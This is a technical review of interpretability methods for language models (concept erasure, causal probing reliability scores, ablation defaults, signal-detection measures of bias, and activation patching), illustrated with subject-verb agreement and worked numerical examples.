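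The control also shows how much accuracy remains when an erasure removes everything. For grammatical relations, it removed 779 random directions, which almost certainly cover all 768 dimensions, so every word was left with the same state. Accuracy was 4.67%, and it was the same in the version with hidden words when one control removed 900 random directions. The likely explanation is that BERT predicted one default word everywhere, which was correct 4.67% of the time.

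The number of directions removed can even reverse the conclusion. For detailed word classes, the original study reported 12.31% accuracy after INLP and 56.47% after random erasure, which suggested that BERT used the feature. When the experiment was repeated, INLP needed more rounds, so the control removed more random directions and lowered accuracy more than INLP did.

A further check in amnesic probing adds the correct labels back to the erased states. If the missing feature caused the drop, accuracy should recover. It rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% with mean projection and LEACE, and to between 87.1% and 96.6% with INLP. The newer methods did better on this check, but the highest accuracies exceed the intact model's 94.12%. When the word was hidden, adding the labels after mean projection raised accuracy to between 64.7% and 67.0%, compared with 57.0% for the intact model. The correct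 word class is a strong hint about a hidden word, so accuracy could recover even if the erasure had removed something else.

### Scoring an intervention with a second probe

INLP uses probes to decide what to erase, so testing the result with the same probes would be circular. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) instead use validation probes trained only on intact states from separate sentences. They took sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" from Wikipedia, hid the verb, and changed BERT's internal state at the verb's position. One validation probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and another does the same for the noun just before the verb. On intact states in the final layer, the probes were right 99.4% and 88.4% of the time, respectively.

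Training these probes on the raw sentences would have mixed the subject's number with that of the attractor, the noun before the verb. In the test data, 24% of subjects are plural when the attractor is singular, and 44% when it is plural. A probe for the subject's number could therefore become more accurate by using the attractor's number. Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a selection of sentences in which the two numbers are independent. They left the correlation in the training data for the interventions because researchers can't always remove it in practice. An intervention on the subject's number may then also change how the model represents the attractor's number, which makes it harder to tell a default answer from agreement with the attractor.

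Completeness measures whether the intervention changed the subject's number as intended. With two labels, the formulas are short. If the intervention should turn singular into plural or the reverse, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new number. If it should remove number altogether, and p is the probability of plural, then

completeness = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

This is 1 when the probe gives both numbers 50%, and 0 when it is certain of either one.

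Selectivity measures whether the other noun's number stayed the same. It compares the second probe's probabilities before and after the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − D / D_max

D is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and D_max is the largest D possible from the starting probabilities. If the probe's probability for "singular" falls from 90% to 70%, D is 0.2, D_max is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.78.

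Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness is close to 0, so its reliability is too.

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger chat model, using sentences from the same collection. The table gives both models' final-layer scores as completeness / selectivity / reliability.

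| Method | Aim | BERT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | replace number | not tested | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 |
| AlterRep | replace number | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 |
| FGSM | replace number | 0.89 / 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 |
| PGD | replace number | 0.73 / 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 |
| AutoAttack | replace number | 0.84 / 0.37 / 0.51 | not tested |
| INLP | remove number | 0.33 / 0.78 / 0.46 | not tested |
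| RLACE | remove number | 0.30 / 0.78 / 0.43 | not tested |

AlterRep uses the classifiers that INLP trains. It removes the state's components along their directions, then moves the state to the singular or plural side of each classifier's boundary. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack make small changes to the state so that a nonlinear probe predicts the other grammatical number. RLACE removes directions, as INLP does, but chooses them by optimizing against a classifier trained to recover the feature.

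FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were the most reliable methods in BERT's layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a feature may not be an effective way to test whether a model uses it.

They also found that more reliable interventions changed BERT's choice of verb more. Part of this trend follows from what the methods are designed to do. Replacing the subject's number perfectly should make almost every verb wrong, and AlterRep came close. Removing it perfectly should leave BERT with its default answer, which is right for some sentences. Since 69.8% of the subjects are singular, accuracy would be about 70% with a singular default and 30% with a plural one. A smaller drop after INLP than after AlterRep therefore doesn't prove that INLP failed.

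The Llama results support AlterRep over FGSM and PGD, but they don't test removal. PGD's completeness of 0.54 is also hard to interpret. The validation probe may have given near-even probabilities for most sentences, or PGD may have switched the grammatical number completely in about half of them and left the rest unchanged.

HDMI, the method Khorasani and colleagues propose, needs no probe to choose its direction. It changes the final state to raise the logit of the other verb form and lower that of the original. This gave the highest reliability on Llama, so pushing towards the other verb also changed the grammatical number that the probe detected. But a change from "greets" to "greet" after HDMI isn't evidence that the model uses number, because HDMI pushes towards "greet" directly.

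High selectivity can come from a probe's default output. Khorasani and colleagues also used sets of template sentences, where the second probe predicted the type of the most recent preposition. In one set with relative clauses, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 on Llama and on the small model Pythia-70M. These sentences probably contain no prepositions, so the probe would have learned to output "none" whatever the intervention did.

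### What a probe should report when nothing is left

The low completeness of INLP and RLACE depends on the assumption that a validation probe should give singular and plural 50% each after a perfect removal. Canby and colleagues defend this by contrasting the validation probe, which was not trained on erased states, with a new probe that was. The new probe can learn how often each label occurs, so its best answer for every sentence is the label distribution, here 69.8% singular. In their view, the validation probe should read out whether the frozen model encodes singular or plural, so it should give each 50% when a state encodes neither.

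They are right about the retrained probe, for the same reason that optimal ablation can return the class frequency. Their argument about the validation probe is weaker, because that probe has had no chance to learn either the label distribution or equal probabilities for erased states. Its answer depends on the weights and bias term it learned from intact states.

The one-sided model from the previous section shows the problem. Its number unit, a, is 4 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, and its margin for the plural verb is a − 1. Suppose a probe separates the two groups halfway between them:

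P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2a − 4))

On intact states, this probe assigns a probability of 98% to the correct number. The next table shows the results when a has the same value in every sentence, which leaves no information about number.

| Value of a | Probe's probability of plural | Completeness | Model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero) | 1.8% | 0.04 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.24 | 0.0 |
| 1.2 (mean, 70% singular data) | 16.8% | 0.34 | +0.2 |
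| 2 (halfway) | 50.0% | 1.00 | +1.0 |

All four replacements remove the information completely, but their completeness scores range from 0.04 to 1.00. The neutral value also differs between the probe and the model. At a = 2, the probe gives singular and plural equal probabilities, while the model's log-probability for "greet" is 1 nat higher than for "greets". At a = 1, the model gives the two verbs equal probabilities, while the probe gives the singular 88%. The model can therefore have a default when the probe's probabilities are equal, and it may not answer "greets" even when the probe gives the singular a high probability.

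INLP moves every state to zero along the directions it removes, wherever the singular and plural states were. LEACE leaves the average state unchanged, so the two methods could get different completeness scores even if both removed all the information.

INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe gave its favored number, singular or plural, a probability of about 83% on average. The score would be the same whether the probe always favored the singular, in which case the erasure may have been perfect, or always favored the correct number, in which case the probe could still identify the number of every subject. A probe that fell back exactly on the label distribution would score 0.60, so class frequencies alone don't explain INLP's result, but a probe's bias on unfamiliar states can be stronger than those frequencies.

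Some of the shortfall probably reflects incomplete erasure. Canby and colleagues found higher completeness for INLP and RLACE with linear validation probes than with nonlinear ones, as we would expect if the erasure had left traces that only a nonlinear probe can detect. We can't tell from this how much of the 0.33 comes from such traces and how much from the probe's own bias.

Comparing the probe's answers for singular and plural subjects after the erasure would separate the two. If its AUC is about 0.5, the probe no longer distinguishes singular from plural subjects, even if it calls every subject singular. A new probe trained on the erased states can then detect information that the validation probe missed. The model may not use this information, however, because the frozen model can't learn a new way of reading the state, as Canby and colleagues point out.

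### A state that matches no sentence

Canby and colleagues attribute the low scores to the idea of removal rather than to INLP or RLACE. If an intervention changes "boy" from singular to plural, the model's internal state for the same sentence with "boys" is an example of what the intervention should produce. No English noun has its number "nullified", so there is no real state with which to train or check a probe for removal. The paper supports this explanation by comparing INLP with AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but is much more reliable.

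The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two methods have different targets. AlterRep gets a perfect score for any state far enough on the correct side of the probe's boundary, while INLP has to put the state exactly on the boundary. In the example, setting a to 10 would give a completeness of almost 1 for the plural, although no sentence produces a value above 4. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out states that match no input, which Canby and colleagues acknowledge replacement can also create.

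Still, the objection applies to ablation in general, because the later layers may never have received zeros or averages in training either. An ablated model may answer "greets" because that is its default when evidence is missing, or because its weights happen to produce a singular verb from an unfamiliar state. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the ablation alone.

But a real sentence can leave its subject's number unclear, even though every noun is either singular or plural. In "The sheep near the car", the subject could be either, and the model still has to choose a verb. States from such sentences are a natural comparison for ablated states. If the ablated model prefers "greets" after "The boys near the car", and the intact model prefers "greets" after "The sheep near the car", a singular default becomes more plausible. If the intact model prefers "greet" after the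 "sheep" sentence, the ablation itself more likely caused the singular verb. The comparison also needs versions with "cars" instead of "car", to rule out the possibility that the verb is agreeing with the nearer noun.

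## Measuring the default and comparing with chance

An ablated model that always answers "greets" ignores the subject, but its accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the test sentences have "greets" as the correct answer.

| Test sentences | Accuracy of a model that always answers with the singular |
|---|---|
| 50% singular subjects | 50% |
| 70% singular subjects | 70% |
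| only singular subjects | 100% |
| only plural subjects | 0% |

Even on balanced data, average accuracy can hide a strong bias towards one answer. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple yes-no questions about short stories, with "yes" correct for half of them. The model got 59.0% right, where chance is 50%, and gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time. It must therefore have been right on practically every question where its favoured answer was correct, and on only about 18% of the others. Accuracy rose to 87.9% after Bhatt and Ivanova subtracted a constant from each answer's log-probability, which suggests that the model could already tell most of the "yes" questions from the "no" questions.

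Two models with opposite tendencies can also have nearly the same average accuracy. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on a test of whether a model should call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) are 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. An ablation study therefore needs to give the accuracy for each label and, for agreement, to give it separately for singular and plural attractors.

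The margins contain more information than the answers. If an ablation only changes the constant, the margins of singular and plural sentences all move by the same amount, so the gap between the two groups stays the same. If it removes the evidence about number, the groups overlap. They also overlap if the experimenter has zeroed a one-sided plural unit, but then only the plural margins move, to where the singular ones were. Plotting both groups before and after the ablation distinguishes these cases, which accuracy alone can't do.

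In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found an almost pure shift in GPT-3 without any ablation. With one prompt, the model labelled many negative film reviews as positive. Raising the probability threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 68%, which is the same as subtracting about 0.75 nats from every margin, would have made it right on 94% of the reviews.

### When a score is below chance

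After ten units were ablated, the Italian LSTMs of Lakretz and colleagues were right about only 10% of plural subjects with singular attractors. 50% is a poor baseline for this score because, on a test set that contains only plural subjects, a model that ignores the subject scores 0% if it always answers singular and 100% if it always answers plural. A score far below 50% on one label shows that the model leans towards the other label, but not why.

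On balanced data, 50% is the right comparison. Let H be the share of plural answers to plural sentences and F the share of plural answers to singular sentences. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + (H − F) / 2

If the answers are unrelated to the subject, H equals F and the expected accuracy is 50%, however strong the default is. The model scores reliably below 50% only if it chooses the plural more often after singular subjects than after plural ones. Attractors with the opposite number can cause this, but a constant alone can't.

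Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes the same argument about models that judge whether a text is by a human or an AI. A bias towards "human" affects all texts alike, so it can't make human texts score as more AI-like than AI texts. If a model scores them that way, it must be treating some evidence for one answer as evidence for the other.

Whether a score is reliably below 50% depends on how many independent observations the test contains. With 1,000 independent sentences, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 46% is roughly 2.5 standard errors below chance. But test sentences are seldom independent. Many studies use *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A program generated the pairs from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*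 (2023) criticizes their low structural diversity. If 1,000 sentences come from 20 templates and the model treats all the sentences from one template alike, there are effectively only 20 observations. The standard error is then about 11 points, so 46% is less than half a standard error below chance.

Laubrock deals with this by resampling whole groups of related texts. The procedure draws groups at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this 1,000 to 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these scores give the confidence interval. For agreement, a group could be all the sentences from one template or with the same subject noun.

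### Separating discrimination from preference

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, splits a pair of answer rates into two numbers. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.645. With H and F as above,

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The sensitivity d' is the distance between the average margins of plural and singular sentences, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance between the model's threshold, a margin of zero, and the midpoint of the two averages. Here a positive c means the model leans towards the singular. The formulas assume that the margins in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.

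We constructed the following cases. The last column gives the accuracy the model would reach on balanced data if we added the constant that brings c to 0.

| Case | H | F | d' | c | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.29 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Ablation A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.46 | 52.5% | 57% |
| Ablation B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 69% | 82% |

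For ablation B, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05. Their difference is 1.80, and minus half their sum is 1.15.

Both ablations make the model choose the singular for most plural subjects. Ablation A removes almost all of the model's ability to distinguish singular from plural subjects, so correcting the threshold hardly helps. In ablation B, the model keeps more than half of its original d', but its preference shifts toward the singular. A researcher who saw only the fall from 95% to 40% on plural subjects might conclude that the ablated units held most of the information about number, when much of it still reaches the output.

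Laubrock describes a case of this kind. In pilot work, four commercial models judged short German chat messages and rated their confidence. None of them called more than 16% of the AI-written messages AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognized at most 14% of those it had written itself. Yet Claude's confidence ratings tended to rank AI messages above human ones, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. The ratings of GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, tended to rank them in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34. The two models gave similar yes-no answers, but only Claude's could be explained mainly by a shifted preference for answering "human".

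Changes inside a network can also move the preference with little effect on discrimination. Dong and colleagues added a direction to the internal state of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The share of examples on which the model called a tool rose from 37% to 55%, and the criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by 3.2 points. They also trained four models to imitate their own altered versions. This shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, and a random direction of the same length didn't have this effect. An ablation could have a similar effect by removing a push towards one answer.

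The rates become less useful when a model nearly always gives the same answer, because a rate can then be 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy, a log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of plural answers and 1 to the number of sentences. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses this correction to study refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit.

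With this correction, a model that always answers with the singular correctly gets d' = 0 on 100 singular and 100 plural sentences, and c = 2.58. With 1,000 of each, c rises to 3.29 although the model hasn't changed, so such a value only shows that the lean toward the singular is at least that strong. Unequal groups cause a worse problem, because with 700 singular and 300 plural sentences the corrected d' is 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the model has a slight ability to distinguish singular from plural.

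The margins avoid this problem. Laubrock calculates sensitivity from their AUC:

d' = √2 · z(AUC)

Suppose an ablation subtracts the same amount from every margin in the intact model above, enough to make every answer singular. The d' computed from the answer rates falls to 0, but the order of the margins hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.99 and the d' computed from it is still 3.29. The AUC can't reveal a default, as with Schiffman's inverted scores, so a paper has to report it with c or the share of plural answers.

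The AUC also helps when the two groups have different spreads. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) compared the log-probabilities that three models assigned to their correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. In a constructed example for grammatical number, singular sentences have an average margin of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and plural sentences have an average of +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The answer rates give d' = 2. If an ablation subtracts 2 from every margin, the answer rates then give d' = 3, although the two groups are just as easy to separate. The AUC is 0.91 in both cases.

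We also can't assume that a manipulation changes only the preference because it looks as if it should. Cacioli had predicted that temperature, the number by which a model divides its logits before it samples a word, would change only the preference. Raising the temperature did shift the criterion, but it also increased the AUC.

The criterion combines every kind of bias, including a preference for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from a real reluctance to act by reversing the question. In the original wording, "Yes" means that using the tool is a wise choice. In the reversed wording ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), "No" means this instead. A preference for the word "No" therefore makes the model look cautious in the original wording and rash in the reversed one. Averaging the criteria from the two wordings cancels the preference, and half of their difference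 measures it. For four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent caution was a preference for "No". The other 12 remained cautious after this preference was removed.

For subject-verb agreement, testing both "is" against "are" and "greets" against "greet" serves a similar purpose, because the singular form is more common in the first pair and the plural form is more common in the second.

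### Measuring a default without an ablation

A researcher can also look for a default in the intact model by giving it an input that contains no evidence. Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review with their labels, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. A model without a preference would give each label a probability of 50%. GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%, a margin of 0.48 nats over "negative".

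Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that label receives after an empty input. With two labels, this gives the same answers as subtracting 0.48 from every margin in favour of "positive". The method improved average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks.

This default depends on the prompt as much as on the model. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a smaller GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The measured default also depends on the empty input. Accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, and 79.4% with "the man", so the two inputs must have measured different defaults. Zhao and colleagues average over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string, which reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the average may still not be neutral.

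Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Batch Calibration*, which is that a supposedly empty input can be evidence for one of the labels. When a model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question and both are "N/A", it leans towards saying that it does, probably because the two texts match. The black squares were similarly evidence for a label when they made an image classifier predict crossword puzzles.

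*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts and averaged over several draws. Zhou and colleagues found this method failed on the same kind of task. They suspect the model finds accidental connections between the random words and the examples in the prompt.

Another method is to average the model's scores over a batch of real inputs and subtract the average. This needs no empty input or labels, but as with mean ablation, the result depends on how often each label occurs in the data.

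Bhatt and Ivanova solve this by averaging over a small set with equal numbers of each label. They compared the three approaches on Llama 3.1 8B. On four groups of multiple-choice exam questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points and made its answers more lopsided. The two methods that use real inputs changed accuracy on these questions by less than a point.

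The default answer, as used here, is what the model prefers when no evidence reaches the output. Balanced averaging finds the midpoint between the two groups of margins, which is a good way to correct a model's threshold but doesn't measure the default. In the constructed one-sided model from the section on ablation methods, the midpoint is a margin of +1, but if an unclear subject leaves the number unit at zero, the margin is −1 and the model answers with the singular. The criterion c has the same limitation because it is also relative to the midpoint.

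Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction from one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Transfers succeeded only 10.42% of the time between models, 10.42% between prompt formats, and 21.93% between datasets. Anyone claiming that a model defaults to "no" or to the singular therefore has to specify the prompt and the kind of sentence.

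For agreement, the "sheep" sentences from the previous section are less artificial than "N/A". For factual questions, Zhao and colleagues moved partway toward natural input by replacing only the name, as in "N/A was born in". But "sheep" alone isn't enough, because a model may have learned that writers usually mean several sheep. Its plural verb would then reflect knowledge about sheep rather than a general default. Testing other nouns with identical singular and plural forms, such as "aircraft" and "species", would help rule this out.

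Even a carefully measured default in the intact model can differ from the default that ablation exposes. After "sheep", which can be singular or plural, the network sets the number units to a value that may differ from the zero or average an experimenter would insert. Training has also adjusted the later layers to sentences like these, but not to ablated states.

The two cases also differ in what remains elsewhere in the network. "Sheep" gives no part of the network a clear number, whereas an ablation after "boys" may leave weaker plural cues intact, along with later components that counteract the change. So if the two defaults disagree, we can't simply call one of them the true default. If they agree across several nouns, verbs and replacement values, the result is much less likely to be an artefact of the ablation.

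### Controls with random units

Removing units can harm a model whatever those units encode, so researchers compare the chosen units with random ones. The random set should contain the same number of units, preferably from the same layers. Its units should also have values of similar size, because overwriting large values changes the internal state more than overwriting small ones. In most of Macocco and colleagues' models, for example, zeroing the outlier dimensions did far more damage than zeroing the same number of random units. With directions, matching only the number can fail for a different reason, because INLP's directions overlapped in amnesic probing and the random ones hardly did.

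Laubrock adds directions to the internal state and matches random directions to the studied one in two ways. In one run, he uses the same step length for every direction. But the same length can be a small change along a direction where states vary widely and an extreme one where they hardly vary, so in the other run he moves two standard deviations along each direction. He calculates the p-value from the studied direction's rank against 100 random ones, so it can't be lower than 1/101. With only four random sets, the lowest possible value would be 1/5.

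In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used random units in a study of seven models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on the 67 grammatical phenomena in *BLiMP*. For each phenomenon, they used half of the sentence pairs to select the 1% of units whose absolute activations differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units and measured accuracy on the other half, counting a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

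| Units ablated | Replacement | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1% | mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

With zero ablation and small sets of units, the selected units clearly mattered more than random ones. At 5% of units, ablating random units caused most of the same damage. Switching from zeros to means also narrowed the gap, because the average drop barely changed for the selected units but more than tripled for random ones. Without the random control, zero and mean ablation would have looked like equally good evidence that the selected units mattered.

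Kryvosheieva and colleagues also report that the drops under zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The high correlations support zero ablation less than they seem to, because mean ablation was almost the same operation in those five models. The paper describes the mean as one number averaged over all units in all layers, not a separate average for each unit, and in those models it was nearly zero. The extra damage from random units must therefore have come mostly from Gemma and GPT-2.

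The averages also hide large differences between models. Zeroing the selected 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop was about 3.9 points instead of 7.61. Because each figure combines all the pairs for a phenomenon, none shows whether the ablated models were biased towards singular or plural verbs.

### Checking both kinds of sentence

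A random control can still make units look specific when they affect all sentences. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, guarded against this by requiring three results at once. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions that were more active in ungrammatical sentences than in grammatical ones, in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. If such directions detect violations, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable. The three criteria, each relative to a random set of equally many directions, were:

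- F1: the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences rises by more than with the random set.
- F2: the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and not significantly differently from the random set.
- F3: after the ablation, the ungrammatical sentences have the higher average log-likelihood, and the difference is larger than with the random set.

Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 of the 13 groups of phenomena met the numerical requirement of F1 in at least one layer, but only between 1 and 6 met that of F2. Only one group, in GPT-2, met all three requirements with statistical significance. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the ablation raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while ablating random directions changed it by −0.021. But the ablation also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.229, so the directions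 mainly affected how probable any of these sentences was. Hardy and Padó conclude that information about violations can't be cleanly separated from general information about the sentence.

The negative result is partly due to strict criteria. With enough sentences, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so F2 can fail for an effect that hardly matters. For irregular word forms, the change in grammatical sentences was 0.016, compared with 0.029 for random directions, yet this counted as a failure. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, would work better here.

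F3 has a different problem, because it includes the preference the model had before the ablation. For agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these boys", removing the directions raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and of grammatical ones by only 0.046. F3 is meant to detect this selective effect, but the result failed F3 because the ungrammatical sentences had started about 0.66 lower than the grammatical ones. For island effects, which concern where a question word can appear, the ablation lowered the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences slightly more than that of grammatical ones, but the result still had the sign that F3 requires. Subtracting the intact model's difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would have removed this preference.

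## Replacing a value instead of removing it

To remove grammatical number from a network, an experimenter has to insert a value that means neither singular nor plural, and there may be no such value. Activation patching avoids this problem by inserting the value that a component takes in another real sentence. If the component represents number, inserting its value from "The boys near the car" should make the model continue "The boy near the car" with "greet".

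### Patching between paired sentences

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The boys near the car" and save the output of every component at every position.
2. Run it on "The boy near the car" and record the margin between "greet" and "greets".
3. Run the singular sentence again, but overwrite one component's output at one position with the saved plural value. The later layers then work with the altered state.
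4. Calculate how far the margin has moved towards that of the plural sentence:

share = [m(patched) − m(boy)] / [m(boys) − m(boy)]

A share of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a share of 1 means the model treats the singular sentence like the plural one. The experimenter then repeats the procedure in the opposite direction. AlterRep also replaces one grammatical number with the other, but it calculates the new value from classifiers instead of taking it from a sentence.

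The two sentences should differ only in the subject's number, because the patch also copies everything else the component carries. Patching an early layer at the subject amounts to swapping "boy" for "boys", so a large effect there is expected. A patch at the position where the model predicts the verb is more informative, because the model must first move information about number there from the subject.

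The constructed cases below show how patching differs from ablation. Each component adds directly to the plural margin, and the last three columns show how much the margin changes.

| Component's contribution | Set to zero | Plural value put into singular sentence | Singular value put into plural sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 after plural, −2 after singular | −2 for plural, +2 for singular | +4 | −4 |
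| +4 after plural, 0 after singular | −4 for plural, 0 for singular | +4 | −4 |
| +2 after both | −2 for both | 0 | 0 |

The component in the last row supports a plural default. Zeroing it can turn some plural verbs into singular ones, but never the reverse. Patching it has no effect, because its value is the same in both sentences. Patching a component that represents number changes verbs in both directions, from singular to plural and from plural to singular. If the experimenter removes all evidence about number, only the constant support for the default remains, so answers change only towards the default.

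Patching can't distinguish the first two rows. If it shifts the output in both directions, the component carries the difference between singular and plural, but it may not have a separate signal for the singular. Patching also doesn't show which verb the model would choose without any evidence of number.

### One signed direction in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used patching to trace grammatical number through the small model Gemma 2B. Each pair of English sentences had one singular and one plural subject, and the model had to continue each sentence with a verb such as "has" or "have". At the last position, most of the patching effect came from attention head 7 in layer 13. One head in layer 17 also promoted the correct verb, while another in that layer suppressed it.

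The head in layer 13 influences the verb largely through later MLP neurons, especially neuron 2069 in the same layer. Gemma's MLPs compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two values, so it can be strongly negative as well as positive. A positive activation of neuron 2069 raises the scores of plural forms such as "are" and "were", while a negative one raises those of "is", "has" and "was". The head raises the neuron's activation after plural subjects and lowers it after singular ones.

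This is better evidence that the model represents singular number than patching alone can give. Here a singular subject produces its own signal, which favours singular verbs, whereas the one-sided plural unit in the English LSTM stays near zero after a singular subject.

The head's outputs varied most along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction in English sentences and then added it to the head's output in Spanish ones. Spanish verbs with singular subjects became plural, and subtracting the direction made verbs with plural subjects singular. The most likely next words other than verbs stayed largely the same, which is evidence against general damage. But the researchers chose the step size on separate validation sentences, so the result shows that the direction can change a verb's number at a suitable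 strength, but not how much it normally affects it.

In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the English direction completely reversed the preference for plural verbs in Spanish, but adding it to sentences with singular subjects only narrowed the margin. The model may have a singular default and still represent the singular. Suppose that positive margins favour the plural, the head adds +2 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones, and the rest of the network adds −1. The intact margins are then +1 and −3. A step of 2.5 towards the opposite number changes them to −1.5 and −0.5, so the model answers with the singular both times. A full swap, which moves each value by 4, would reverse both answers. A fixed step can therefore make a default look like the whole explanation even when the feature has two active values.

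### Ways that patching misleads

Patching can move the answer in only one direction even when there is no default. Suppose units a and b are both 4 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, and the later layers use whichever value is larger. Putting a's plural value into the singular sentence switches the answer to plural, but putting a's singular value into the plural sentence changes nothing, because b is still 4. If the later layers use the smaller value, the pattern reverses. In both cases, patching a and b together moves the answer both ways. A one-way result is therefore a reason to look for a second copy before concluding that there is a default.

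Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a less obvious error in 2023 that affects experimenters who patch along a direction instead of replacing a component's whole output. In a simple version, unit u is +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, but the later layers don't use it. The later layers would add 3w to the plural margin, but unit w is always 0, so neither unit helps to choose the verb.

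Plural and singular sentences have different positions along the direction that weights u and w equally, because they differ in u. To give the singular state (−1, 0) the plural position, the patch adds (1, 1), which produces (0, 1). Since w is now 1, the margin rises by 3. The opposite patch lowers it by 3, so patching both ways doesn't expose the error. Replacing both units completely exposes it, because w is 0 in both sentences and the margin doesn't change. A direction is suspect whenever it has a larger effect than the whole component that contains it. The risk is greatest when a search picks the direction for its effect on the output, since the search can find combinations like this one.

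The state (0, 1) also never occurs in a real sentence. Grant and colleagues found in 2025 that common interventions often push internal states outside their natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers aren't affected by them, but others activate normally inactive pathways, as w does here. Patching whole components reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a real plural value can still form an unfamiliar combination with the rest of a singular sentence.

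### Redundant copies and the removal curve

Ablation can miss a feature entirely if the model has redundant copies of it. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) studied a language model of 125 million parameters in which some feed-forward units combine two values between 0 and 1 into "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating it changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a unit that responded to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

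Oskin concludes that training spreads each feature over many units, so researchers who ablate only single units will underestimate the feature. Ablating a direction removes the contribution of every unit that writes along it. The ratios somewhat overstate the case, because the random directions matched the studied ones in length but not in how much the states vary along them.

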